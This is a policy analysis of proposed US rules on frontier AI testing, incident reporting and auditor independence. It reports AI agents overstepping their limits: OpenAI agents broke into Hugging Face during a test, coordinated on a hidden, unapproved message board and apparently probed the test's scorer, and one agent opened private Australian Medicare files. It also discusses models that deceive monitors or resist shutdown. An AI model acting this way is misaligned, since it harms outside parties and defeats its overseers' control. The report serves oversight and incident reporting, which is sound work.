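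Congress would still have to decide what happens if the government doesn't finish testing in time. Under American merger law, companies that notify the government of a large merger can usually complete it after 30 days unless officials take further steps. A similar rule for AI would push the government to work quickly, but an understaffed tester would let dangerous models through. ARI prefers the opposite rule, at least when the regulator and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. It would have the developer stop further development or deployment until they resolve the dispute. That would protect the public from an untested safeguard, but it would also let a slow or stubborn regulator hold up a company for months.

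Some developers now accept limited delays. Common Dreams reports that Amodei's November 30 outline includes independent testing, with government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. A compulsory wait would hurt Anthropic less than a voluntary one, because its American rivals would have to wait too.

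### Political control

The Fable 5 directive is the best reason to worry about a president's influence over testing. A president could press the tester to punish a developer by finding fault with its model, or to help a friendly one by approving its model quickly. Putting CAISI into law would not prevent this by itself. Under the June draft, according to DLA Piper, the Secretary of Commerce would have appointed CAISI's director, and the president can dismiss the Secretary. Congress also could not simply protect the head of a powerful new agency from dismissal, because the Supreme Court held in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) that the president must be able to remove an agency's sole director at will.

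ARI and Sexton both answer that the government already controls releases, but without rules. ARI claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If a statute listed the grounds for blocking a model and required evidence, a developer could ask a judge to compare the government's decision with the test results. Nobody could make that comparison for Fable 5, because the government published no results. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would also limit its examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions.

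This answer works better against unfair restrictions than against unfair approvals. Halyard would have a strong reason to sue if the government blocked H-4 without good cause. If the government approved a dangerous H-4 as a favor, members of the public would usually have no right to sue until H-4 had harmed them or was about to. Private verifiers would help somewhat, because a president would find it harder to pressure several firms than one office. But the Secretary of Commerce would still appoint the official who licenses those firms.

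### Trade secrets and stolen weights

A government tester would also have to protect the information it collected. S. 2938 worries companies the most because it lets the Energy Department demand model weights. If the department kept copies from every developer, a spy who broke into one system could steal all of the leading American models. In December 2020, the department disclosed that hackers had got into its business networks, although it found no sign that they had reached its national security systems. The government later linked the hackers to Russian intelligence.

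Companies may not be keeping their weights very safe either. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing them, and so has more extensive access to American frontier models than the US government has. Even if he is right, a second copy in a government building would give thieves another target. Government examiners could avoid making that copy by testing models on the developer's own computers. The FRONTIER Act would let companies require their auditors to do the same.

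The law already offers some protection for other secrets. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorization can go to prison, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it reveals trade secrets it had promised by statute to keep confidential. These protections don't stop an examiner who has learned how Halyard trains its models from taking a job at a competitor, so ARI would restrict such moves.

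If federal scientists tested H-4 in a classified laboratory and cleared it for release, secrecy would also prevent outside researchers from checking their methods or repeating the tests. Private testers would have to withhold the most dangerous details too, but they could publish more about how well a model resists attack or hides its behavior. Cantwell's combination of government and private testing would let outsiders check some of the government's work, but not the weapons tests, where the government's advantage is greatest.

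## What developers must report, to whom and how soon

The developer of a frontier model usually learns of a danger before any outside examiner does. Halyard's engineers, for example, would be the first to know that H-4 had solved 62 nerve agent problems, or that an agent built on H-4 had broken into somebody's server. Several proposals would require developers to share what they know in three kinds of report. A transparency report is public and accompanies a new model. A confidential risk assessment goes to the government every few months and covers models that only the company's staff use. An incident report goes to the government after something has gone wrong, usually within days.

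### The 2023 reporting rule

The federal government has demanded reports on frontier models once before. Biden's October 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government require companies to answer questions about the country's industrial base. The order covered any company developing or intending to develop a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

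These companies had to tell the Commerce Department what training they had under way or planned, who held the model weights and how those weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The White House announced in January 2024 that the department had begun to compel these reports. The Defense Production Act generally keeps companies' answers confidential, so the public never saw them.

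In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Companies would notify the bureau every quarter of any covered training they had done or planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer its questions. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and did not do so afterward.

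Biden created the reporting duty by executive order and the next president ended it without Congress, so supporters of reporting now want a statute. Biden's order also covered planned training runs, which the current bills mostly leave out. Halyard would have had to report H-4 while still planning the training run, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government might first hear of H-4 after Halyard's staff had started using it.

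In *Message Incoming* (June 2024), Croxton, Robusto and colleagues proposed a voluntary alternative, a national hub where developers could report failures, security breaches and other hazards to the government. They also asked where a whistleblower inside a company would go. Congress has not created the hub, so the main federal proposals now are for compulsory reports.

### Public reports on new models

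Under the FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer would also have to produce a transparency report after significantly changing an existing model, such as by publishing its weights, if the change called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Part of the report is routine product information, such as the languages the model supports. The more useful part covers the results of the developer's risk assessments and how much outsiders took part in them.

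Leading developers already publish much of this in documents called system cards, so the bill would mainly add legal consequences. A developer could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in the report or give a false impression, although the bill excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details, but would have to explain each redaction and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The June draft required the explanation but not the copy, so officials could not easily have checked whether developers had redacted honestly.

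A developer could also delay publishing its transparency report if it released a model confidentially for security reasons, as long as it sent the report to the Under Secretary by the time of release. It would not need a transparency report for a model it never released outside the company.

Anthropic (2026) proposed more demanding public reports in its June framework. Besides a system card for each significant new model, a developer would publish a risk report every six months on all the models it offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. Someone who read only the public version should be able to reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone with all the company's information. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version and publish a review that discussed whether the redactions were appropriate.

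A developer would find it hard to meet this standard with a long document that avoided the main danger. The framework would also cover Petrel, which has almost no revenue, because it applies to any company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, even one below the alternative threshold of $500 million in AI revenue. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, says that Anthropic's draft bill, which reached the press in October, has stronger transparency provisions than the FRONTIER Act but weaker enforcement.

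### Confidential reports on models used internally

The FRONTIER Act would also require large and very large developers to send the Under Secretary a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. They would have to do this at least every three months, unless the Under Secretary agrees to another reasonable schedule. The June draft only told CAISI to set up a channel for such reports. It set no schedule and did not clearly require developers to use the channel.

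California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already has a similar requirement. Large developers must send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and preferred its disclosure requirements to the technical mandates in a bill from the previous year.

Under a quarterly schedule, the government might still not hear for three months if Halyard's staff started using H-4 without its filter the day after a summary went out. Even then, the FRONTIER Act requires only a summary and sets no minimum length or contents. Halyard could write two pages concluding that the risk was low, and an official with no access to the tests would have little basis for questioning that conclusion.

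The Under Secretary could compare those two pages with the report from Halyard's IVO. Tamarack would have no IVO, so the only outside check on its summaries would be the annual compliance audit.

### What counts as an incident

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them.
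- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer or user loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Three of the four require no harm, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents that leading developers had recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A law that required reports only after a catastrophe would not have covered any of them.

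However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control". The term could mean only a model that its developer cannot shut down, or it could include any agent that takes a serious action nobody told it to take. Developers would prefer the narrower reading if every report might lead to an investigation.

California's SB 53 is narrower, requiring developers to report stolen weights and loss of control only if they lead to death or bodily injury. If thieves copied H-4's weights, the FRONTIER Act would require Halyard to report the theft within days, but SB 53 would not require a report until somebody was hurt. Anthropic's June framework drops the injury requirement for stolen weights but keeps it for loss of control.

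The June draft of the Great American AI Act, by contrast, required too many reports. It counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a reportable incident, which would include every time a user tricked a filter. If H-4 had 100 million users and one in a million got past the filter on a given day, Halyard would have 100 incidents to report from that day. Obernolte and Trahan removed this trigger in July and added the ones for catastrophic harm and deception.

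Representative Moran has proposed a separate bill that deals only with reporting. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that he introduced it on June 25 as H.R. 9477, without cosponsors, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Moran wants the government to have "the information needed to act quickly" when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers the bill covers.

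The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has the longest list of reporting triggers. Developers would have to report a model that tries to evade oversight, resist shutdown or get into systems without authorization, even if the attempt fails. They would also have to report any attempt to steal model weights that had a credible chance of success. The bill covers dangerous capabilities too, so H-4's score of 62 might itself require a report if it showed that the model could help an amateur make a nerve agent. Biden's order also required developers to report test results.

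Moran's bill also covers near misses. Suppose H-4 gives a man working instructions for a nerve agent, and he fails to make it only because a supplier refuses to sell him one ingredient. Halyard's safeguards did nothing to stop him. The bill would require a report, because only luck or somebody else's conduct prevented a serious risk to the public.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

The table compares the rules for incident reports. The Anthropic row describes its June framework, which is the basis of its draft bill.

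| Rule | Who reports | Main triggers | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | All frontier developers | Access to weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, dangerous deception | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce; state attorneys general who opt in | Access only for staff who need to know | $1 million per violation per day |
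| Great American AI Act draft | Frontier developers with over $50 million in annual revenue | Access to weights, failed safeguards, loss of control | 15 days from discovery | Director of CAISI; state attorneys general who opt in | Access only for staff who need to know | $1 million per violation per day |
| Moran's bill | Developers that Commerce designates | Evasion of control, threats to weights, dangerous capabilities, near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Secretary of Commerce | Exempt from public records laws; limits on use against the developer | $2 million per violation per day |
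| Anthropic's framework | Developers above 10<sup>25</sup> operations that meet a revenue or spending threshold | Stolen or maliciously altered weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control with injury, dangerous deception | 15 days from discovery or reasonable belief | A government agency | Exempt from public records laws | Rises with repeat violations and global revenue |
| California | All frontier developers | Access to weights or loss of control with injury, catastrophic harm, dangerous deception | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records law | $1 million per violation |
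| New York (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Close to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Close to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Some emergencies have shorter deadlines. California's is 24 hours in urgent cases, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Both House texts by Obernolte and Trahan would also give developers 24 hours to alert law enforcement if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Moran would have Commerce set a faster deadline for any imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

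Illinois also has a law that, like California's and New York's, combines transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the legislature passed the bill shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft.

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Under the FRONTIER Act, it starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so Halyard could not wait to finish a long investigation before telling the government. A rule that starts the period at "discovery" leaves a company more room to argue that it was still checking.

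Moran's bill is the only one in the table that would require individual reports to be passed on to Congress. If a report described an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. It would have 30 days to tell them about any supplemental report. The bill sets no clear deadline for passing on a less urgent first report. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive a yearly report of anonymous, combined information, starting by January 2028. Readers might still guess which company had an incident because so few companies train frontier models.

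### The Hugging Face break-in

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they had coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not approved. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on July 20 and disclosed this the next day, calling the event an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to CFO Dive.

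The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident by July 23. Agents that attack an outside company against their developer's wishes fit most ordinary meanings of "loss of control", although no one had stolen OpenAI's weights and the damage was far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The June draft would have required a report by August 4, both because of the loss of control and because the safeguards around the test had failed.

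Moran's bill would have required a report by July 27, if Commerce had already designated the models. The bill exempts behavior that occurs during a test only if the test was designed to elicit that behavior. The break-in happened during a test of whether OpenAI's agents could hack, not whether they would escape and attack a real company.

California's law was already in force, but it may not have applied. The break-in injured nobody, so the only possible trigger for a report was deception. A regulator would need to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, and that this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The hidden message board is some evidence of deception. But METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, which suggests a narrower aim than escaping OpenAI's control. If the law did apply, the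 report was due on August 4. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23, but its law had not taken effect, and there would be similar doubts about whether it covered the incident.

Under Anthropic's June framework, a duty to report would also have depended on the deception trigger. The company then changed its draft bill. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft requires a report when a model "breaks containment and gains access to outside systems". That describes the Hugging Face case almost exactly. If the draft keeps the June framework's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on August 4. thezvi objects that high damage thresholds would have let the incident go unreported, but this objection applies to the trigger for catastrophic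 harm, and the new trigger Cimino describes has no such threshold.

OpenAI announced the incident publicly before all of these deadlines, so none of the rules would have made it public sooner. But the required reports to the government could have included details that a company may leave out of an announcement, such as which safeguard failed. Under the FRONTIER Act, Hugging Face could also have filed a confidential report if it suspected that a frontier model was involved. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but may ignore one from a member of the public. Ignoring such a report would be a mistake in a case like this, where the victim noticed the incident first.

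### The Australian Medicare files

The case in Australia took longer to come to light. On June 18 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on September 10.

Moran's bill covers this case most clearly, because it lists attempts to "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". The June draft would apply if a safeguard should have kept the agent out. The FRONTIER Act is harder to apply, because an agent that opens files it has no right to see may have escaped its developer's control or may have followed a careless instruction. California's law almost certainly would not apply, since there is no sign that anyone was hurt or that the agent deceived OpenAI. Anthropic's new trigger would apply only if the agent had broken out of an environment meant to contain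 it.

OpenAI learned of the access at some point in August, so each deadline below is a range.

| Rule | Would the access count? | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | If it was a loss of control | August 4 to September 3 |
| Great American AI Act draft | If a safeguard failed or OpenAI lost control | August 16 to September 15 |
| Moran's bill | Yes, for a designated model | August 8 to September 7 |
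| Anthropic's draft, with a 15-day deadline | If the agent broke containment | August 16 to September 15 |
| California | Almost certainly not | No report |
| New York | Probably not | No report |

A report to Commerce on September 10 would have been late under the FRONTIER Act and Moran's bill, whichever day in August OpenAI found out about the access. Under a 15-day rule, a report that day would have been on time only if OpenAI had found out on or after August 26. If OpenAI found out on August 1, the maximum fine for a single violation would be $37 million under the FRONTIER Act and $66 million under Moran's bill.

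The longer delay came before any reporting deadline began. OpenAI learned that the agent had opened the files between 44 and 74 days after it happened. Finding the incident a month sooner would save more time than cutting a deadline from 15 days to three. After one of its own models accessed the internet during an evaluation, Anthropic concluded that developers should "do better monitoring of evaluation results", CFO Dive reported. Other provisions of the FRONTIER Act require large developers to explain how they identify incidents and provide for IVOs to assess the monitoring at very large ones. But a company that monitors carefully will find more incidents, and so have more to report, than one that doesn't.

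These reports also go to American officials. Neither the FRONTIER Act's reporting provisions nor Moran's bill would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government, even though it owned the files and could do the most to protect the people in them.

### Too many reports

Companies that fear a fine may report more than they need to. This happened in Britain after European privacy rules introduced a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches in May 2018. By September, Britain's privacy regulator was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line. About a third came from organizations that decided, after talking to the regulator's staff, that they had nothing they needed to report.

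The problem should be smaller for frontier AI, because only a few companies would report and they can afford lawyers who know the rules. Many reports can also be useful if the recipient is ready for them. NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, most of them about events in which nobody was hurt. Its analysts screen the reports for hazards that need quick attention.

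A vague definition is a more serious problem than a broad one. In March 2022 Congress passed a law that would make operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, report major cyberattacks within 72 hours. It left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define which attacks counted. CISA proposed a definition in 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which criticizes OpenAI's federal blueprint, points out that the definition was still not settled four years after the law passed. It also objects that "loss of control" has no agreed method of evaluation.

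The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this delay because it defines incidents in the statute and gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set up a reporting channel. Developers would still have to guess what "loss of control" means. Congress could settle the Medicare case, and many like it, by making unauthorized access to an outside computer system a separate reporting trigger, which Moran's wording already comes close to doing.

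### Whether a candid company pays for it

An incident report could become evidence against the company that wrote it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general who opts in would receive the reports and could also sue developers that violate the reporting rules. Halyard's lawyers might therefore make each report as short and vague as the law allows.

Moran's bill protects the reports to encourage companies to be frank. No one could use a report, or material created only to prepare it, against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. The protection doesn't cover the underlying facts, so someone injured by H-4 could still demand Halyard's server logs in a lawsuit and use them to prove the case.

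A second, more troublesome restriction would bar federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting law itself. They could still use it to prevent a risk to public safety. If Halyard reported that its filter had failed, an order to fix the filter might count as prevention or as regulation, and Halyard could ask a court to decide. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section has no such restriction, so officials have more freedom to use the information, but companies have less reason to volunteer details.

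In aviation, a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and NASA removes names before it shares the report. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Separately, airlines and other operators must immediately notify federal investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents. Congress could do the same for AI by requiring reports of serious incidents, without special protection, and protecting voluntary reports of honest mistakes and near misses. Hiding a reporter's identity would be difficult, though, because there are only a few frontier developers.

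### Leaks

A detailed report on how a user got past H-4's filter would help others do the same, and a collection of such reports from every developer would be an attractive target for hackers. In January 2024, for example, hackers exploited a flaw in an outside company's software to enter a CISA system that held security plans for chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that they had taken any data, but warned the plants that the hackers might have seen it.

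Moran would exempt reports from federal and state public records laws, and the FRONTIER Act would limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The FRONTIER Act would also let any state attorney general sign up to receive incident reports and quarterly risk summaries, which could put copies in dozens of offices with very different levels of security. A first report could reduce the danger from a leak by describing the type of failure and its consequences but not the exact method. Officials who needed the method could inspect it at the company.

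### Whether officials can act on what they learn

A report is of little use if its readers can't act on it. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that under the FRONTIER Act the government "can see a lot, but still only act on large events". The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's report, but the bill provides no general budget for staff to do so. A reviewer who read about the Medicare files, for example, would need technical staff to determine whether the same agent could get into American systems.

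Aviation's reporting system grew out of a failure of this kind. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what a controller's clearance allowed. Federal investigators found that the FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers interpreted clearance terms differently, but had not resolved this in time.

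Weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported it and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. An FAA program to collect such reports attracted few because pilots worried about penalties. NASA took over the collection in 1976 and now sends hazard alerts across the industry.

AI developers face a similar problem, because an agent that escapes one company's test environment may use a weakness that other companies' environments share. Anthropic's framework would create channels for developers to warn one another about attempts to copy their models. Moran's bill lets Commerce share reports with other agencies, but neither it nor the FRONTIER Act's reporting section has a procedure for warning other developers.

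## Whether evaluators paid by developers can be independent

An official who reads Halyard's quarterly risk summary can't easily tell what it leaves out, so most of the proposals rely on an outside evaluator to check the company's work. Under both the September accord and the FRONTIER Act, Halyard would choose and pay that evaluator and could replace it. An evaluator that wants to keep the contract therefore has a reason to be lenient.

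How strong that reason is depends on what the evaluator stands to lose either way. Let *C* be the value of the client's future business, and *r* the amount by which a harsh report raises the chance of losing it. Let *V* be the value of the evaluator's whole business, and *q* the chance that the government catches a lenient report and shuts the evaluator down. Leniency pays if

*r* × *C* > *q* × *V*

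Suppose Halyard's future fees are worth $50 million to its verifier, and a harsh report makes Halyard 30 percentage points more likely to leave. A harsh report then costs the verifier $15 million on average. Suppose also that a verifier caught being lenient loses all its clients. If Halyard is its only client, leniency is profitable unless the government catches at least 30% of lenient reports. A verifier with four clients of that size has $200 million to lose, so catching 7.5% would be enough to deter it. But if only about five companies need a verifier, few verifiers will have four clients.

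Halyard could also end up with a lenient verifier without anyone being dishonest. Suppose three verifiers look at the same evidence about H-4 and sincerely estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 500, one in 1,000 and one in 5,000. If Halyard can learn roughly what each estimate is before signing a contract, it will probably hire the third verifier. More competition would make this worse, because a developer choosing among ten verifiers is likely to find an even more optimistic one.

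Fees are only one source of dependence. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that evaluators often recruit from AI companies, and that the recruits may own shares in their former employer that they can't yet sell. Other staff may hope to work for a developer later.

Industry funding does less harm when the company paying can't choose its examiner. FINRA and INPO are both funded by their members, but a broker or nuclear plant operator can't switch to a more lenient inspector.

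### The Gujarat pollution trial

The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from a two-year randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who sampled each plant's air and water emissions three times a year. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing inaccurate reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

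Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, although the necessary samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably not taking the samples at all.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

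1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the samples and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat visits earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

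Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. In repeat visits to the same plants, 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

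Some firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Part of the difference is due to a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limits barely rose.

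Plants had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the trial. Honest reports might have less effect under the FRONTIER Act, because it doesn't list a poor assessment as a violation.

The trial tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers didn't randomize that change separately. They also warn that the results may not apply to other fields. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading ten days later with the same equipment, but two competent verifiers might honestly disagree about whether H-4's safeguards are adequate. This makes leniency harder to detect in AI and gives a developer more room to choose a favorable opinion.

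### Credit ratings and aircraft certification

In the United States before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings and the agencies' drive for market share. It also blamed flawed computer models and weak public oversight. Many of those securities would have failed even with honest ratings, because house prices fell across the country.

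A study that Duflo and colleagues cite isolates the effect of payment more clearly. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign rating agencies to new securities, much as the Gujarat trial assigned auditors. The final law sent the idea to the SEC for study, and the SEC never put it into effect.

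Boeing's case is more extreme, because its own employees did much of the certification. In 2020, after investigating the 737 MAX, the House Transportation Committee found "inherent conflicts of interest" in this arrangement. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the aircraft's new flight control software activated by mistake, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived possible undue pressure.

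The closest equivalent in AI is the internal team that each company promised to set up under the September accord. But embedded evaluators could face some of the same pressure after a year in Halyard's offices, especially if Halyard pays them and can end the arrangement. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the people who represent it and made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with their work. The developers' pledges to host evaluators don't include comparable legal protection.

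### Payment and conflict rules in the AI proposals

The September accord calls for an "independent" outside auditor but has no detailed test of independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited assessments and would probably profit from stricter rules, but her question is fair because the accord sets no minimum qualifications for auditors.

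The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act bars financial interests between a developer and its compliance auditor, and forbids any payment that depends on the audit's results. Anthropic's draft bill also bars tying an evaluator's pay to its findings. Under these rules, a developer couldn't offer its auditor a bonus for a clean report, but it could still pay a flat fee this year and hire a more agreeable auditor next year.

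Two other gaps could matter. The ban on financial interests applies to the auditing organization, so an individual auditor who still owned $2 million of Tamarack shares would have to disclose them in the report but might be allowed to take part. The bill also doesn't clearly prevent the auditor from selling Tamarack other services. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for Enron. It failed to expose the fraud that destroyed the company the following year. In 2002, Congress barred auditors of public companies from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

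For IVOs, the bill leaves most of the conflict rules to the Under Secretary. An IVO would have to report its funding sources and check its own staff and leaders for conflicts, and the lead assessor would have to certify that the IVO had none. But the ban on payments tied to results appears only in the section on compliance auditors. Unless the Under Secretary extended the ban to IVOs, the bill wouldn't expressly forbid Halyard from paying its IVO more for a favorable assessment. The Under Secretary could still treat such a deal as a loss of independence and revoke the license.

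The bill would also bar an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission in a report, but its fines for violating the verification rules apply only to developers. A dishonest verifier would risk its license, and its staff might face prosecution under the general federal law against lying to the government. Neither penalty would apply to a verifier that sincerely resolved every doubt in its client's favor.

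The Government Accountability Office's yearly report on the verifier market would help with this less obvious bias. The office would have to evaluate verifiers' independence from the AI industry, identify threats to it and recommend changes. But if the bill became law in July 2027, the first report would be due by July 2028, when there might be no licensed verifiers to study.

The table compares the main proposals with the Gujarat trial.

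| System | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who rechecks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Random assignment | A central pool, at a flat rate with accuracy pay in the second year | Independent engineers, for a random 20% of readings |
| September accord | Developer | Developer | Nobody specified |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Developer | Developer, with no payment tied to results | Nobody specified |
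| FRONTIER Act IVO | Developer, from licensed organizations | Developer, under rules still to be written | Another assessment, if the Under Secretary orders one |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body organizes the tests | Mostly industry, through the body | Federal overseer, in a way still to be settled |
| ARI's first phase | Government | Government, for its own examiners | Nobody specified |

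The FRONTIER Act's verification system resembles Gujarat's old system more than the reformed one. Under both the Act and the old system, a company hires and pays an examiner who needs official approval and can lose it. The American version has some advantages, because the Under Secretary would get each report at the same time as Halyard, and an official can watch three verifiers more closely than dozens of audit firms.

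The Under Secretary could add rechecks like Gujarat's by ordering extra assessments. If the order goes to Halyard, the bill doesn't clearly require Halyard to use a different IVO, so the Under Secretary would do better to assign the assessment directly to a second verifier. Matching Gujarat's 20% recheck rate would be manageable, since five very large developers would produce at least ten assessments a year and a second verifier would have to repeat two of every ten.

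Under Hassabis's plan, Halyard would pay into a common budget and could not pick its own tester. In that respect the plan is closer to the Gujarat trial than the FRONTIER Act is, even though industry would have more influence over the body as a whole. Developers could still jointly press the body to be lenient to all of them. Under ARI's plan, developers would have no choice of examiner until private verifiers joined the federal ones, and only some choice after that.

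Other proposals, such as the pooled funding in Anthropic's June framework, mainly address how evaluators are paid. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rely on developers' own tests or on vendors they select. A clearinghouse could provide a central pool like Gujarat's, but developers would still have an advantage if they could choose among the evaluators it funded.

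The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) sets out eight conditions for effective outside assessment and warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". If H-4 injured somebody, for example, Halyard could show a jury a favorable report from a verifier it had chosen. The report might help Halyard's defense even if another verifier would have reached the opposite conclusion.

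### How current evaluators are funded and get access

Few organizations do this work today, and most are nonprofits. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among the small groups that Anthropic and OpenAI have turned to for help. It quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who says that the problem is partly money and that evaluators need "a viable business model".

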